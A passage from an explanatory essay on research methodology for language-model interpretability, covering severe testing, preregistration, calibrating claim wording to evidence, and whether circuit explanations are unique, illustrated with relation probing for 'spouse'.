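Changing the labels reduces the gap by 39 points, and then adding examples reduces it by another 10. In the opposite order, adding examples reduces it by 24 points and changing the labels by 25. Averaging the two orders gives 32 points for labels and 17 for examples, with 10 points unexplained. Both orders are worth reporting along with the averages, because the effect of each change depends on whether the other has already been made.

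### Severe tests

A result can agree with an explanation without being good evidence for it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that evidence must come from a severe test. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) gives the minimum requirement: a claim has not passed one if researchers did little or nothing that would have refuted it. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) gives two conditions. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and the test must have been very likely to produce a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. For example, a high exam score is good evidence that a student has mastered the material if students who haven't almost never score so well.

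By this standard, the jump from 40% to 93% would be a severe test of the claim that precision for "spouse" is low only when similar labels are available, but not of the broader claim that confusable labels are the cause, because two other explanations also predict the jump.

A larger sample doesn't remove this problem. With 500 sentences in each condition and precision near 40%, a rise of 10 points would occur by chance in only about one in 1,600 experiments. The experiment is therefore a severe test of whether precision changed, but not a severe test of what caused the change.

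In Mayo's account, "very likely" refers to how often a result would occur if researchers repeated the experiment many times. Rubin (2025) objects in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that this assumes we know which features of an experiment matter and must stay the same. Mayo does not regard this as a difficulty. But in the sixteen-relation case, repeating the study could mean drawing new sentences for the same relations, using another prompt or choosing new relations. The correlations would probably hold for new sentences but might not for new relations. Researchers should therefore state which kind of repetition their error rates refer to.

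### Fix the predictions in advance

Researchers should define "shrinks" and "same" numerically before the experiment begins. For example, they could decide that a reduction of at least 30 points counts as "shrinks", less than 10 counts as "same", and anything in between suggests a partial cause. Without set thresholds, they could interpret a reduction of 15 points as support for whichever explanation they prefer. The plan should also list any relations to exclude.

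Preregistration means publishing such a plan with a date, so that others can compare it with the final analysis. Rubin accepts that this can help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense, because it exposes selective reporting. But if researchers are allowed to depart from the plan after seeing the data, even to improve the analysis, nobody knows how often the procedure would produce a false result. A partial remedy is to write likely changes into the plan as rules, such as dropping any relation with fewer than 100 usable sentences. Researchers can then simulate the procedure with these rules and estimate its error rate.

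Rubin also argues that preregistration makes no difference to severity as the philosopher Karl Popper defined it:

severity = probability of the result given the hypothesis and background knowledge / probability of the result given background knowledge alone

The severity of a test is the probability of the result if the explanation is true, divided by its probability without assuming that explanation. Neither probability depends on when the researcher wrote down the hypothesis. If an explanation gives a result a probability of 90%, but the result had an 80% probability anyway, the severity is only about 1.1. If the result had a 10% probability anyway, the severity is 9. This is another reason to prefer experiments in which one explanation makes a prediction that its rivals don't share.

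Old data can provide a novel test of a hypothesis, as long as nobody used them to construct or select it. Mayo (2018), in *Taboos of Induction and Falsification*, notes that scientists already knew about Mercury's irregular orbit when it became strong evidence for general relativity. FewRel's 64 other relations have been public since 2018, but they qualify because Popovič and Färber did not use them to find their correlations.

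### Match the wording to the evidence

The same experiment can justify one sentence and not another. Joshi and colleagues match claims to the three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. Applied to relations, their scheme looks like this:

| Evidence | Supported claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe identifies "spouse" from the activations | "Spouse" is decodable at this position | The model represents marriage here and uses it |
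| Replacing part of the activations changes the answer | Changing this part affects the answer on the tested prompts | This part is the mechanism for recalling spouses |
| A rerun of one sentence, with an account of what stays fixed | The model would have named someone else in this case | The same would happen with other sentences |

In the second row, the intervention shows that this part is sufficient to change the answer, not that it is necessary.

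Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. They classified "predicts" and "is decodable" as words for associations, "mediates" and "causally affects" as words for interventions, and "encodes", "represents" and "computes" as stronger still. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method established. The figure fell to 47% when they excluded cases that depended only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

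These percentages are rough because language models did the classification, and seven of them agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. The scheme also treats "may encode" as equivalent to "encodes", although "may encode" is a weaker claim. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from", so the study is better evidence that the vocabulary is ambiguous than that half of the claims are wrong.

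The following sentences about the sixteen relations show the difference. The first two are invented, and the third contains Popovič and Färber's own words:

| Original sentence | Sentence that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Language models encode relations with few objects more clearly. | Across sixteen relations, linear probes trained on five sentences per relation were more precise for relations with fewer objects in Wikidata. |
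| Superposition makes marriage hard to read from a model's activations. | In four models, the probe's precision for "spouse" was 37% to 40%, and overlapping directions are one of several possible reasons. |
| The results suggest that "linear relation probing is not primarily lexically driven". | On average, about half of the probe's positive evidence came from tokens that were not characteristic of the chosen relation in its training prompts. |

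Experiments could justify stronger versions of the claim. If subtracting a second relation raised the probe's precision for "spouse" by 20 points and a random subtraction did not, a researcher could write that interference from the second relation lowers that precision in the tested model. The result still wouldn't show that superposition explains the differences among all sixteen relations.

### Does a useful predictor need a mechanism?

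Some researchers would object that this effort is unnecessary if the correlations are useful. Joshi and colleagues discuss one such argument, by Nanda and colleagues, that interpretability researchers should judge their methods by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Suppose a company wants to know whether a probe will recognise the relation between people and their employers. It could count the employers in Wikidata, expect low precision and choose another method. If such predictions are usually right, the company doesn't need to know why.

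Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work there and fail elsewhere. In this example, if the cause is that generic relations are hard for the model to identify, a large answer set should remain a warning sign in other tasks. But if the cause is confusable labels, the prediction will fail when "employer" has no similar label to be confused with, and the company will reject a good probe.

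The company could also test the predictor directly, without any theory of the mechanism. The 64 unused relations would be a good start, but they come from the same collection of Wikipedia sentences, so they wouldn't show whether the predictor works on emails or chat messages. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing of this kind partly solves the problem. A well-tested predictor may be enough for choosing among relations in familiar text. Knowing the mechanism is most valuable when conditions will change in ways that nobody has tested.

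### When several explanations pass every test

Even after good interventions, more than one explanation may fit the results. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a network on XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could check every circuit, meaning every subset of its components and connections that leads from the inputs to the output.

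They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit as a sequence of logical steps. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps under intervention. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn up to four functions at once. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks differ drastically from language models. They also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, so their totals exceed the number of distinct algorithms.

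Later research on language models suggests that some of this variety is harmless. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits contained different connections, but they also worked on the tokens used to find the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

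Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small models to follow two rules that relied on different components. The method detected the difference, so their main result suggests that circuits can have different connections and still compute the same thing. That result doesn't resolve the harder case in the XOR network, where two different algorithms passed the same tests.

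*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative groups were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. A unique explanation may therefore be hardest to find for relations that a model identifies poorly. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) concludes that evidence from circuits is not robust to reasonable changes in the analysis, which is a reason to report results from several defensible analyses instead of one.

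Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not always need a unique explanation if the ones they have let them predict or control the model's behaviour. In the sixteen-relation case, researchers could report all the explanations that survive and make firm claims only about what those explanations share. For example, if confusable labels and some newly proposed explanation both pass every test, researchers could still state how much precision for "spouse" rises when they replace the similar labels, because that result holds under either explanation.
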